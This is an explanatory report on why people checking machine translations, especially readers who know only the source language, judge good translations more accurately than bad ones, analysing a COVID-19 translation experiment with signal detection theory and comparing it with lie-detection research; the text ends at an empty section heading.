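# Human error detection in machine translations and other AI outputs: why good outputs are judged more accurately than bad ones

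## What does a person need to know to check a machine translation?

People who use machine translation have to decide whether to act on the translation, send it on or publish it, often while able to read only one of the two languages. Researchers have found that people get this decision right more often when the translation is good than when it is bad. *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) tested the decision with English speakers who knew little or no Spanish, and one of its examples shows the difficulty. Most COVID-19 cases in children are "mild or moderate" in the English text but "leves a críticos" (mild to critical) in the Spanish.

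The English original is the source and the Spanish output is the target; the same words also name the two languages. Researchers rate translations on two dimensions, which Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, trace to work by White and colleagues in 1993. Fluency is how natural and well formed the text reads in the target language. Adequacy is how much of the source's meaning the translation preserves. The Spanish sentence is fluent: its grammar is in order and the adjectives agree with their noun. Its adequacy fails at the point a parent would care about most, and then fails again a few words later, where the pneumonia that some children get has become "severa neumonía", severe pneumonia. (A Spanish writer would more likely put that adjective after the noun, but this is a matter of style and no clue to the missing meaning.)

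A critical error is one that changes the meaning in a way that could cause harm. The sentences in the experiment come from a dataset that the same three researchers built earlier for *AskQE*. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) took existing translations of COVID-19 texts and had the language model GPT-4o plant errors of chosen types in them. They class an error as critical if it alters a word or phrase so that its meaning changes, leaves one out, or adds one that brings in new meaning. Misspellings, reordered words, synonyms, a strengthened adjective or adverb, and added detail that the context already implies count as minor. Translating "moderate" as "critical" is plainly an alteration. The added "severe" is harder to classify, since it could be seen as a change of intensity or as new medical information. Both changes make the disease sound worse than it is, but an error that made it sound milder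 could read just as smoothly and might keep a sick child at home.

The type of error alone doesn't determine whether a translation is fit to use, so Ki and colleagues asked five people fluent in both languages to sort 40 translations into those that were safe to share as they were and those that needed review by a bilingual person. In what follows, "good" translations are those in the first group and "bad" translations are those in the second. The researchers kept ten of each for the experiment. Half of the good translations had a minor error, such as a synonym or a misspelling. Nine of the bad ones had a critical error, and the other had only a changed intensifier, which most of the bilinguals still wanted someone to review.

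The bilinguals were unanimous about the ten good translations. On the bad ones, their agreement averaged 0.8, or about four people in five, even though the researchers had chosen sentences with high agreement. So even a fluent speaker of both languages would not match the "bad" label every time, and 100% is probably the wrong standard for anyone else judging bad translations.

### What each reader can see

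The English speaker who wants to pass the guidance on to a Spanish-speaking neighbour is a source-only reader, who knows exactly what the message should say but can understand almost none of the translation. This reader can check only the length of the Spanish, its numbers and names, and any words that resemble English ones. In this sentence, an attentive reader could catch the error from those resemblances alone, because "críticos" looks like "critical" and nothing in the Spanish looks like "moderate". This is partly due to the language pair. In Hindi or Chinese, two of the other languages in the AskQE dataset, the same reader would have little to check beyond the digits.

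The neighbour is a target-only reader and has the opposite difficulty. This person can judge fluency directly, notice when a text contradicts itself, and compare it with what they already know. A careful Spanish reader might find it odd that most cases are "mild to critical", since that range covers almost everything. But this only hints at a mistake, and the reader cannot work out the English wording from it.

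A serious error can be harder to notice in the translated text than a minor one. Two sentences that Xiao and colleagues wrote for an experiment in a language museum in Washington show this. Visitors saw a Spanish message about a place in the museum with an English translation, and had to choose which of two pictures it described. "Miré un instrumento de cuerda en una vitrina" (I looked at a string instrument in a display case) was translated as "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase". Any English reader can see that something is wrong, but can still pick the picture with the instruments behind glass. "Pisé letras y señales de muchos idiomas" (I stepped on letters and signs in many languages) was translated as "Write letters and signs of many languages". This error is harder to notice because the English is passable, but it points the reader to a wall of sticky notes instead of the correct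 picture, a floor covered in lettering.

Only a bilingual person can compare the two texts and judge adequacy directly, but a checker needs more than the two languages. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) points out that professional translators usually also specialise in a field such as law or medicine, and that they work from a brief that states the translation's purpose and intended readers. A bilingual neighbour would spot "críticos" at once but might well miss a wrong term for a class of drugs, because seeing that error takes knowledge of pharmacology as well as Spanish.

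Whether a user can read the source or the translation depends on the task. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (Savoldi, Ramponi and colleagues, 2025) notes that people who want the gist of a foreign text typically lack the source language, while people who want to communicate lack the target language. A conversation involves both situations. A nurse who uses a phone to talk with a Polish patient cannot read the Polish translation of her own words, and when the reply arrives in English, she cannot read the Polish original. Ki and colleagues tested source-only readers and left target-only readers to future work, so their results do not necessarily apply to target-only readers.

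### Who does the checking

More than a billion people ask Google for translation help each month, according to Yao (2026), in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*. Yao, a vice president at the company, puts the volume at around a trillion words a month across Google Translate and Google's search and camera tools, or very roughly a thousand words per person. The service covers almost 250 languages, and the most common pair is still English to Spanish, the pair in the "mild or moderate" sentence. These are the company's own figures, published for an anniversary, and they leave out people who ask another company's chatbot for a translation, a group that is no longer small. In *Automatic translation in public services*, İlkılıç, Koponen and Nurminen (2026) surveyed Finnish public employees in autumn 2025 and found that 52.4% of those who used automatic translation at work had used a chatbot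 for it.

Xiao and colleagues cite a 2021 estimate that 99.97% of these users are not professional translators. No survey covers how many of the billion have been taught to use machine translation, but workplaces where such training is most expected give some idea. *Uses of AI Translation in UK Public Service Contexts* (Vieira, 2024) surveyed 2,520 people in British health and social care, legal services, the police and the emergency services, and a third had used machine translation at work. Of the 829 users who described their experience, 72.2% said their workplace training had never mentioned it. Almost nine in ten were still at least somewhat confident that they could get past a language barrier with it. They most often needed to translate from English into Polish, and few of them knew any Polish.

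The Finnish results are less worrying. In that survey, 41.9% of users recalled some mention of automatic translation in training, though a passing remark in a talk about AI would have counted. Many respondents also translated between Finnish, Swedish and English, which they knew at least in part, so they fell somewhere between readers of one language and full bilinguals. Most knew no Russian, Ukrainian or Arabic. The two surveys can't show a trend, because the British sample consisted largely of health and care workers and the Finnish one had hardly any. İlkılıç and colleagues also recruited through contacts and forwarded emails, so their respondents do not represent the Finnish public sector.

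Translation scholars call what such training would teach "machine translation literacy." Savoldi and colleagues describe it as a digital skill that includes writing short sentences, which the software is less likely to get wrong. Learning this is useful, but a nurse who does so will still not be able to read Polish. Xiao and colleagues similarly found that museum visitors who did not know Spanish often went along with a faulty translation because they had no way to assess it, not because they thought it was correct.

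### Four outcomes of one decision

Whatever the checker knows, they must either accept the translation or flag it for review. The translation is either good or bad, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The person accepts it | The person flags it |
|---|---|---|
| **Good translation** | Correct acceptance | False alarm (under-reliance) |
| **Bad translation** | Miss (over-reliance) | Detection |

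The detection rate is the share of bad translations that people flag, so it is calculated only from the bottom row. The false-alarm rate is the share of good translations that people flag, so it is calculated only from the top row. If a checker sees ten bad translations and flags six, the detection rate is 60%, regardless of how they judged the good ones.

The words in brackets come from research on how people use advice from AI systems. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental studies, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. These definitions fit translation well enough, because a person who sends on a translation without reviewing it is relying on it, even though a translation is not quite advice and the software doesn't recommend whether to share the text.

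Ki and colleagues use "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" differently from this report, so their figures can be misread. This report always uses the meanings in the table. In their study, participants judged every translation twice, first alone and then with an aid that gave them information about its quality. The study counts switching from a right answer to a wrong one as over-reliance, and sticking with a wrong answer as under-reliance. Someone who accepted a bad translation both times therefore counts as under-relying on the aid, even though that person relied too much on the translation.

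Many studies condense the four outcomes into overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right. With ten good and ten bad translations, someone who accepts all twenty without reading them is right ten times, for an accuracy of 50%. Someone who flags all twenty also scores 50%, and someone who tosses a coin scores 50% on average. But their detection rates are 0%, 100% and 50% respectively.

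The arithmetic behind this is short. Write *p* for the prevalence, the share of translations in the set that are bad, *D* for the detection rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate. Then

accuracy = *p* × *D* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *F*).

Accuracy is thus a weighted average of performance on the two rows, and the weights depend on the set of translations, not on the person. If one translation in twenty is bad, a person who accepts everything unread is right 95% of the time. Raees and Papangelis make a related point about measuring reliance by how often people agree with an AI system. If the system is usually right, people who always agree with it will do well without distinguishing correct outputs from incorrect ones.

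Even when a test has equal numbers of good and bad translations, so that both count equally toward average accuracy, the average doesn't show which kind people misjudged. In the experiment by Ki and colleagues, participants who had not yet seen any aid judged about 73% of the good translations and 51% of the bad ones correctly, or 62% overall. A more suspicious group that judged about 51% of the good and 73% of the bad correctly would also score 62%, so a clinic could not use that figure to choose between the two groups. The suspicious group would let through roughly a quarter of the bad translations, while the actual participants let through almost half. But it would also send about half of the good ones to a bilingual person unnecessarily, which would take time and money.

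## Do people judge good translations more accurately than bad ones?

In an online experiment by Ki and colleagues, participants judged good translations with 73% accuracy and bad ones with 51%, a gap of 22 percentage points. The study was presented in November 2025 at EMNLP, a large conference on language technology. The result is firm for the twenty sentences that participants saw but less firm for translations in general, because part of the gap may come from how the researchers chose and labelled those sentences.

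### What the participants did

Ki and colleagues recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They asked 165 people about their languages and invited 98 who could read long, difficult English texts without help but knew at most some Spanish words and very simple sentences. Of these, 73 finished the main task, and the researchers excluded one who had failed both attention checks. The remaining 72 rated their Spanish at 1.83 on average on a five-point scale, where 1 meant none and 2 meant a few words and simple sentences, so most must have rated themselves 2.

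Participants imagined that they had read official COVID-19 guidance in English and wanted to share it with a Spanish-speaking neighbour. They saw the twenty English sentences in random order, each with its Spanish translation. For each pair, they chose between "safe to share as-is" and "needs bilingual review before sharing", then rated their confidence from 1 (very unconfident) to 5 (very confident). Each participant then judged the pair again with one of four checking aids, three of which clearly improved decisions.

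Every participant earned $5, and the 25 who got more than 70% of their decisions right earned another $2. The bonus gave participants a reason to try, and mistakes on good and bad translations counted equally against it. In the study, asking for a review took up no bilingual person's time and kept nobody waiting. If anything, this should have made participants quicker to flag a translation than they would be in a clinic or an office, but they still accepted about half of the bad ones.

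### The unaided results

Each of the 72 participants judged ten good and ten bad translations, for a total of 720 judgments of each kind. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| | Good translations | Bad translations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73.3% (70.1 to 76.5) | 50.9% (47.3 to 54.6) |
| Confidence-weighted accuracy | 0.402 (0.351 to 0.453) | 0.024 (−0.034 to 0.081) |

Participants therefore flagged 50.9% of the bad translations (the detection rate) and 26.7% of the good ones (the false-alarm rate). If they had been guessing, they would have flagged both at about the same rate, so they must have picked up something from the Spanish, perhaps from words like "críticos" that resemble English ones. It is unclear from these rates whether they missed the other errors because they could not see them or because they leaned towards accepting translations.

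The gap does not depend on a few unusual participants. Ki and colleagues also published counts of how decisions changed once people saw an aid, and the unaided results for each of the four groups of 18 can be calculated from these counts. The gap was smallest, about 19 points, in the group that would later see backtranslations (69% against 51%), and largest, about 26 points, in the group that would later see highlighted errors (73% against 47%). (In two groups the counts of good and bad translations are off by one or two, too little to matter.) Since nobody had seen an aid yet, these are in effect four small samples of the same kind of people, and all four show the gap. They all judged the same sentences, though, so other sentences might give a different result.

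### What the confidence ratings add

Confidence-weighted accuracy combines whether a judgment was right with how sure the person was. Ki and colleagues took the measure from Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, a study that used discharge instructions from emergency departments. For *N* judgments it is

CWA = (1/*N*) × Σ *s* × *c*/5,

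where *c* is the confidence rating from 1 to 5, and *s* is +1 for a right judgment and −1 for a wrong one. A right judgment made with full confidence adds 1 to the sum and a wrong one takes away 1. A wrong judgment made with the lowest confidence takes away only 0.2. The average can run from −1 to 1.

The score of 0.024 on bad translations means that people placed about as much total confidence in their wrong judgments as in their right ones. They were not necessarily very sure of the wrong ones, because someone who is right half the time scores zero whether they always answer "5" or always answer "1".

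The formula does allow a more exact statement. Write *A* for accuracy, *R* for the average confidence in right judgments and *W* for the average confidence in wrong ones, both as fractions of 5. Then

CWA = *A* × *R* − (1 − *A*) × *W*.

For bad translations this becomes 0.509*R* − 0.491*W* = 0.024. If people's confidence averaged 3.5 out of 5 when they were wrong, it must have averaged about 3.6 when they were right. Whatever the value of *W*, the two averages can't have differed by more than about 0.2 points on the five-point scale. So if two of these participants had disagreed about a bad translation, siding with the more confident one would have helped little.

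On good translations, people's confidence probably matched their accuracy slightly better. If confidence in wrong judgments again averaged 3.5, the score of 0.402 implies that confidence in right ones averaged about 4.0. The two averages would be equal only if people had also been very sure of their wrong judgments, at about 4.3.

Most of the gap between 0.402 and 0.024 comes from the difference in accuracy. If every participant had answered "4" every time, the two scores would have been 0.37 and 0.01. Ki and colleagues describe a high score as a sign of accurate decisions with well-calibrated confidence, but the measure is a poor test of calibration. A person who is right 73% of the time and can't tell which of their answers are wrong gets the highest score by reporting full confidence in all of them, while a well-calibrated person would report some doubt and score lower.

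Xiao and colleagues found that the museum visitors relied on faulty translations without being confident in them. The participants in the COVID-19 experiment may have done the same, accepting translations because they saw nothing wrong and had no better way to check. A confidence-weighted score near zero is equally consistent with this explanation and with overconfidence.

### A second look without help

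Participants saw every sentence twice, so their better decisions with an aid might have come from practice. To test this, Ki and colleagues recruited 18 more people with similar language backgrounds and had them judge the same twenty translations twice in a row with no aid. Their accuracy was 61.3% the first time and 60.5% the second, a difference well within chance. Their confidence-weighted accuracy also changed little, from 0.182 to 0.172. They rated the mental burden of the task at 5.83 out of 7, higher than any group with an aid did, and rated the helpfulness of the second look at 2.89 out of 5.

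Rereading unsurprisingly didn't help, since a second look at the Spanish gives no new information to someone who can't read it. The control group's accuracy of 61.3% lies between the 59.3% and 65.9% that the four main groups scored without aids, which gives some support to the overall level of performance. It doesn't confirm the gap in accuracy between good and bad translations, because Ki and colleagues reported this group's accuracy only for all twenty translations together. The average could even have stayed steady while people's behaviour changed. If they became more suspicious on the second look and flagged more translations of both kinds, their gains on the bad ones could have offset their losses on the good ones.

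### How much depends on the twenty sentences

The intervals in the table are narrow, about three or four points either way. They match what the standard formula gives for 720 independent judgments. These judgments are not independent, because the same 72 people made all of them and some people are better at the task than others. Ki and colleagues give wider intervals for each group's overall accuracy, which seem to take this into account. The highlights group, for example, scored 59.3% without help, with an interval of 7.5 points either way, where the formula for independent judgments would give about 5.

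The small number of sentences is a bigger problem. Each average rests on only ten sentences, which surely differ in difficulty. An English speaker who catches "críticos" might not notice that a Spanish sentence leaves out a condition. Ki and colleagues report averages for good and bad translations, not results for single sentences, so the size of these differences is unknown. As a rough calculation, if the share of people who judged a sentence correctly had a standard deviation of 15 points within each group, the expected gap for new sentences of the same kind would be 22 points, give or take 14. If the standard deviation were 24 points or more, the interval would include zero. That would be a lot of variation, but not implausible for sentences with such different errors.

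The labels are uncertain too, because the five bilinguals who sorted the 40 candidate translations agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa was 0.449, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On the twenty translations that the researchers kept, the bilinguals matched the "good" label every time and the "bad" label about 80% of the time, so even they showed a gap of about 20 points. The English speakers scored 27 points lower than the bilinguals on good translations and 29 points lower on bad ones. By this comparison, not knowing Spanish hurt both kinds of judgment about equally.

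This comparison is rough, because it rests on five people whose own votes decided the labels. The bilinguals may also have disagreed about whether an error mattered rather than whether it was there. But the comparison suggests that some of the gap comes from the labels the researchers used. If two of the ten bad translations were really fine, and participants flagged those two as rarely as they flagged the good ones, the detection rate on the other eight would be 57%, and the gap would shrink from 22 points to 16. Even then, people would have missed more than four in ten of the bad translations.

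Half of the good translations contained minor errors, of which two were synonyms, two were changes of word order and one was a misspelling. The study would have counted a participant as wrong for noticing the misspelling and asking for a review, though that request was arguably reasonable. This could have lowered accuracy on good translations and made the gap look smaller than it would be with perfect ones. The unanimous labels would have had the opposite effect, because they kept borderline cases out of the good set while some remained in the bad set. Results for single sentences would be needed to tell which effect was larger.

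The errors were also synthetic. GPT-4o planted them in reference translations, the human versions against which researchers compare the output of translation software, so the five sentences without an error were not machine translations. The nine critical errors were six altered words or phrases, two omissions and one harmful addition. Planting errors lets researchers control what is wrong with a sentence, but the errors aren't always ones a translation system would make. In one example from the AskQE dataset of Ki and colleagues, a patient describes a pain "right in the center of my chest". The planted "spelling" error changes the Spanish for "chest" to "puedo" (I can), and the dataset counts this as minor, as it does every misspelling. The experiment avoided conversational sentences like this one, but it can't show how often people would catch the errors that current software makes on its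 own.

Ki and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to other language pairs. People would probably be worse at telling good translations from bad ones in languages that give them fewer clues, such as Hindi or Chinese. The gap in accuracy between good and bad translations might grow or shrink, depending on whether people who understand none of a translation tend to accept it or ask for help. The use of a single topic is a smaller worry, since the English text told participants what the translation should say. But people may be more careful with health advice in a pandemic than with a restaurant menu, and the experiment covered only health advice.

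### Related studies from 2026

As of December 2026, no one appears to have directly replicated the experiment. Three studies from 2026 address similar questions, but none reports accuracy separately for good and bad translations. Marine Carpuat, one of the three researchers behind the original experiment, co-wrote two of these studies.

*OUVIA* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026) extends this work most directly, using real errors instead of planted ones. In the study, 174 English speakers who did not know Portuguese recorded requests, such as a question to a pharmacist, and one of four speech translation systems translated them into Portuguese. The speakers rated from 1 to 5 how satisfied they were with the translation, whether they trusted it and whether they would use it. They rated it again after learning how well a Portuguese speaker had answered questions about the message and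 what a bilingual checker thought of the translation. Average ratings fell in all three groups of speakers: from 4.06 to 3.87 among white Americans, from 3.68 to 3.48 among Black Americans, and from 3.76 to 3.35 among native speakers of Hindi.

The checkers gave the Hindi speakers' translations the lowest scores. Yet the Hindi speakers at first rated their translations slightly higher than the Black Americans rated theirs, and rated them lower only after seeing the evidence. Ratings within each group also spread out once people had the evidence, which suggests that their first impressions had not separated good translations from bad ones very well. These results are consistent with people giving too much credit to bad translations that they cannot read. The support is indirect, however, because rating a translation is different from deciding to send it, and Attanasio and colleagues did not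 count how many good and bad translations people would have accepted.

In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) gave 45 people English translations of spoken French, along with the French audio. Participants could accept each sentence or order a professional translation of it, so that a computer program could answer a question about the passage. In 11 of the 16 passages, a mistake by the translation system had led the program to the wrong answer. Participants lost six points if they missed the mistake, and every sentence they sent for retranslation reduced what they could win.

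The 15 people who worked without an aid got the program to the right answer 64.6% of the time. This figure is not comparable to the 62% that participants in the COVID-19 experiment scored on their own, because accepting every sentence in the French task would have scored 31%, and having every sentence retranslated would have scored 100% while earning no points. Han and colleagues do not separate the passages with mistakes from those without, so their accuracy figures can't show whether people did better on the good ones.

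Not knowing the other language may be only part of the difficulty. In an experiment by Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), reported in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, 306 English speakers rated texts alongside the English originals. The texts had supposedly been translated into Chinese and back, but the researchers had prepared them in advance. Some people saw a version ChatGPT had written to be easy to read, and others saw one a researcher had revised to keep more of the original content. With simple stories, people rated the more faithful version 0.58 points higher on a seven-point scale. With passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, the difference was 0.02 points, although the faithful version had again kept far more of the original wording.

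These participants could read both texts and still did not favor the more faithful version of a difficult passage. The evidence is thin. Mao and colleagues used only two texts of each kind, and they tested the two versions in separate periods rather than assigning people to them at random. The interval for the *Meditations* passages runs from −0.38 to 0.41, so the study could have missed a modest preference for the faithful version.

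## Do people fail to see errors, or do they lean towards accepting?

A person who accepts a bad translation may have seen nothing wrong with it, or may have had a doubt that seemed too small to act on. Someone who can't see the errors needs more information, while someone who dismisses small doubts could catch more errors just by flagging more often. Signal detection theory, a statistical model that psychologists have used since the 1960s, can measure the ability to see errors separately from the tendency to accept translations, using only the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

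### Evidence and a cut-off

In this model, every translation gives its reader some evidence that something is wrong. For an English speaker looking at Spanish, the evidence might be a missing number, or the word "críticos" where the English has "moderate". Good translations give some evidence too. In the experiment by Ki and colleagues, the Spanish sentences averaged 29.5 words and the English ones 23.6. Spanish often runs longer than English, but a reader who doesn't know this might suspect that the software had added something.

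In the simplest version of the model, the evidence from good translations follows a bell curve, and the evidence from bad ones follows another of the same width, further to the right. The curves overlap, so some good translations look worse than some bad ones. The reader sets a cut-off and flags every translation whose evidence lies beyond it. The share of the bad curve beyond the cut-off is the detection rate, *D*, and the share of the good curve beyond it is the false-alarm rate, *F*.

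The function *z* turns a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For example, *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. The two measures are then

d′ = *z*(*D*) − *z*(*F*)

c = −[*z*(*D*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. It is 0 for someone who flags good and bad translations equally often, and about 2.6 for someone who flags 90% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. The criterion, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the peaks. A reader with a positive c has an acceptance bias, meaning they need more evidence than a neutral reader before flagging a translation.

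The sign of c depends on what counts as the signal. Here the signal is a bad translation. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models how people take advice from AI systems, the signal is correct advice, so a negative c means a person tends to accept the advice.

### The unaided judgments

Without an aid, the participants in the COVID-19 experiment flagged 50.9% of the bad translations and 26.7% of the good ones. The *z* values of these rates are 0.02 and −0.62, so

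d′ = 0.02 − (−0.62) = 0.64

c = −(0.02 − 0.62) / 2 = 0.30

They could therefore tell bad translations from good ones, though not well, and they leaned towards accepting. A reader with a d′ of 0.64 who saw one good and one bad translation side by side would pick out the bad one about 68% of the time.

The participants detected 51% of the bad translations, which is better than chance because they flagged only 39% of all the translations they saw. Flagging the same number at random would have caught about 39% of the bad ones, so whatever they noticed in the Spanish raised their detection rate by about 12 percentage points.

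Each of the four groups of 18 also showed both weak sensitivity (d′ between 0.52 and 0.86) and an acceptance bias (c between 0.25 and 0.35) before seeing any aid. These values are calculated from the counts that Ki and colleagues published.

### What a different cut-off would do

The next table keeps d′ at 0.64 and moves only the cut-off. The second row describes the participants, and the model supplies the others.

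| Cut-off | c | Good translations judged correctly | Bad translations judged correctly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| As in the experiment | 0.30 | 73% | 51% | 62% |
| Equally far on the suspicious side | −0.30 | 51% | 73% | 62% |
| Low enough to catch nine in ten | −0.96 | 26% | 90% | 58% |

With the same ability to see errors, participants would have judged good and bad outputs equally accurately if they had used a neutral cut-off, and bad outputs more accurately if they had leaned towards rejecting. Their lean towards accepting lowered their overall accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

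The last row shows that when sensitivity is this low, making readers more suspicious helps little. If a clinic told these readers to be suspicious enough to catch 90% of the bad translations, it would also have to send 74% of the good ones to a bilingual person, so it might as well send everything. No cut-off would make these readers reliable, though the best one depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how common bad translations are.

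### Can the two explanations really be separated?

d′ and c are less separate than the formulas make them look. Because c measures how far the cut-off is from the midpoint between the curves, it changes when the midpoint moves, even if the reader's behaviour towards good translations stays the same. If the participants had still flagged 27% of the good translations but the errors had been nearly twice as visible, with a d′ of 1.24, they would have flagged 73% of the bad ones. Accuracy would then have been 73% for both good and bad translations, and c would have been 0, even though the participants were no more willing to flag on a given amount of evidence.

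So an "acceptance bias" of 0.30 could mean that people demanded too much evidence before flagging a translation, or that they demanded a reasonable amount and the errors were too hard to notice. Someone who flags a quarter of all good translations is not obviously credulous. It is safer to read c as a description of how mistakes were split between missed errors and false alarms than as evidence that people were too willing to accept translations.

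There is also a rival model that fits the same two rates perfectly. It supposes that a reader either notices an error or gets no evidence of it at all. Write *q* for the share of bad translations in which people notice the error, and assume that they treat the rest just as they treat good translations, flagging 26.7% of them on a hunch. Then

0.509 = *q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.267

which gives a *q* of 0.33. By this account, people noticed the error in one bad translation in three, and about a third of their correct flags on bad translations were luck. Their main problem was that they couldn't see the errors.

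The all-or-nothing model is quite plausible for a source-only reader. An English speaker either connects "críticos" with "critical" or doesn't. Two of the ten bad translations left something out, and someone who can't read the surrounding sentence may see no sign of an omission. Other clues, such as an odd length, come in degrees, so the truth is probably somewhere between the models.

Confidence ratings could help to decide between the two models. Researchers could rank the answers from "surely safe" to "surely needs review" and work out the detection and false-alarm rates for a cut-off at each point. Plotting one rate against the other should give a bowed line under the bell-curve model and a straight one under the all-or-nothing model. Ki and colleagues collected suitable ratings, but their published averages are not detailed enough for the plot. The choice of model matters less than it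 may seem for deciding how to check translations, because readers would have to flag most of the good translations under either model to catch 90% of the bad ones. They would have to flag 85% of the good ones under the all-or-nothing model and 74% under the bell-curve model.

### How exact these values are

The two rates pool the answers of 72 people, which distorts d′. For example, two people could each have a d′ of 1 even if one is trusting and flags 31% of the bad translations and 7% of the good ones, while the other is wary and flags 93% and 69%. Their average rates, 62% and 38%, give a d′ of only 0.62. If the 72 participants differed much in how readily they flagged translations, their typical sensitivity was higher than 0.64.

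The usual solution is to calculate d′ for each person and then average, but ten translations of each kind are too few to do this well. A person who flagged none of the good ones has a false-alarm rate of 0, and *z*(0) is minus infinity. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies signal detection theory to tests of how well people work with AI, describes a standard correction that adds one half to the number of flags and one to the number of items. Zero flags out of ten then become 0.5 out of 11, or 4.5%. This makes it possible to calculate d′, but for such a person the value depends largely on the correction.

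The choice of sentences matters more. With the same assumed spread in difficulty as before (a standard deviation of 15 points), a new set of twenty sentences could plausibly give a d′ from about 0.3 to 1.0 and a c from about 0.1 to 0.5. Doubtful labels would also affect both values. If two of the ten "bad" translations were really fine, as in the earlier example, d′ for the other eight would be 0.80 and c would be 0.22.

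A positive c does not necessarily mean that people lean towards accepting. With the correction, the votes of the five bilinguals who supplied the labels give a d′ of about 3.2, as expected from people who can read both texts, but also a c of about 0.8, far higher than the English speakers'. The bilinguals' c is positive because of how the researchers selected the sentences, which may also explain some of the English speakers' apparent lean.

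### The same pattern in lie detection

Psychologists had already found a similar gap when they asked people to tell lies from truths. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 published and unpublished reports, with 24,483 judges. In a typical study, 41 people without special training or equipment each judged 16 short statements by strangers. The next table compares the averages from these studies with those from the translation experiment.

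| | Translations (Ki and colleagues) | Statements (Bond and DePaulo) |
|---|---|---|
| Good translations or truths judged correctly | 73.3% | 61.3% |
| Bad translations or lies judged correctly | 50.9% | 47.6% |
| Share of all items accepted | 61% | 57% |
| d′ | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| c | 0.30 | about 0.17 |

(The c for statements comes from the two average rates, and the d′ is the mean that Bond and DePaulo calculated over 207 groups of judges.) English speakers with hardly any Spanish were better at spotting bad Spanish translations than people generally are at spotting lies in their own language. But the English speakers had an easier task, because they could compare the translation with the original text, whereas a liar tries to hide the lie.

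The communication researcher Timothy Levine and his colleagues Hee Sun Park and Steve McCornack documented this gap in 1999 and called it the veracity effect. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, Levine attributes it to truth bias, a tendency to presume people are honest whether or not they are. Someone who mostly answers "true" will be right about most truths and wrong about most lies, even with no ability to tell them apart.

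Bond and DePaulo's comparison of studies fits this explanation. In studies where people caught more of the lies, they recognised fewer of the truths (the correlation was −0.53). If some groups had simply been better judges than others, the two rates should have risen together. After allowing for chance, the share of statements people believed also varied more between studies (standard deviation 8.1 points) than their overall accuracy did (4.5 points). Bond and DePaulo conclude that the studies differed mainly in how suspicious the judges were.

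But the speakers could also have produced this pattern. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, points out that some people seem honest even when they lie and others seem shifty even when they tell the truth, and that most studies use fewer speakers than judges. A study that happened to film honest-looking people would find high accuracy on truths and low accuracy on lies, even if its judges were not especially trusting. Results from twenty Spanish sentences may likewise depend on which sentences were chosen.

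Experiments that make people suspicious avoid much of this difficulty, since they change the judge's state of mind. According to Levine, suspicion makes people less accurate on truths and more accurate on lies, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. A shift in the cut-off alone should produce this pattern. Warnings about possible deception reduced truth bias in these experiments but did not remove it. People's general level of trust seems to work similarly. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* cites a large replication study in which trusting people believed more of what they heard but were no better at detecting lies.

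The reasons people lean towards accepting translations may differ from the reasons they lean towards believing statements. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people hesitate to call a statement a lie because doing so seriously accuses the speaker. Asking for a bilingual review of a translation accuses nobody, but English speakers still leaned towards accepting the translations.

Levine's other explanation may apply better to machine translation. He argues that people believe what they hear by default and consider deception only when something prompts them to. For example, researchers often have assistants pose as fellow participants, and almost nobody suspects them. Ki and colleagues asked about the safety of every translation, so their participants were prompted to consider errors twenty times. Someone using a translation app isn't asked whether the translation is safe. If the same default applies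 to machines, people probably accept more bad translations in ordinary use than they did in the experiment.

### Human oversight as signal detection

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that signal detection theory suits the checking of AI outputs in general. They reason that the human oversight required by laws and ethical guidelines in high-risk settings can't reliably reduce risk unless overseers reliably detect errors. Detection depends on sensitivity and what they call response bias, the tendency to report an error given the evidence a person perceives. Features of the task, the AI system and the person could each affect either one. An organisation that wants better oversight should therefore find out which of the two is the problem before trying to fix it.

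They also count unfair outputs as errors, but they point out that somebody has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can say whether an overseer missed an unfair decision. Translation has a milder form of this problem, since the five bilinguals agreed only moderately on what was safe to share.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions for noticing a problem: the relevant cues are available, the overseer detects them, and the overseer interprets them correctly. For a reader who knows only the source language, the first condition often fails because the cue is a Spanish word they don't understand. Telling this reader to pay more attention would help little.

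*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) provides experimental support for measuring sensitivity (d′) and bias (c) separately. In the experiment, 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, and others saw recommendations from GPT-4 that were right 70% of the time. In the three groups that saw recommendations, c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than in the group without AI, which means that people needed less evidence to say that the theme was there. Neither d′ nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups, so a study that measured only accuracy would have missed this shift. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′ but no difference in c, which also suggests that d′ and c measure different things.

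It is debatable whether the shift is a "hidden bias", as Benk and Miller call it. People without AI were very cautious in this task, with a baseline c of 1.16, so the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. Whether that is harmful depends on whether a false match is worse than a missed one. The participants were also solving puzzles with the AI's advice, which is different from checking a finished text.

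### Where the model fits text badly

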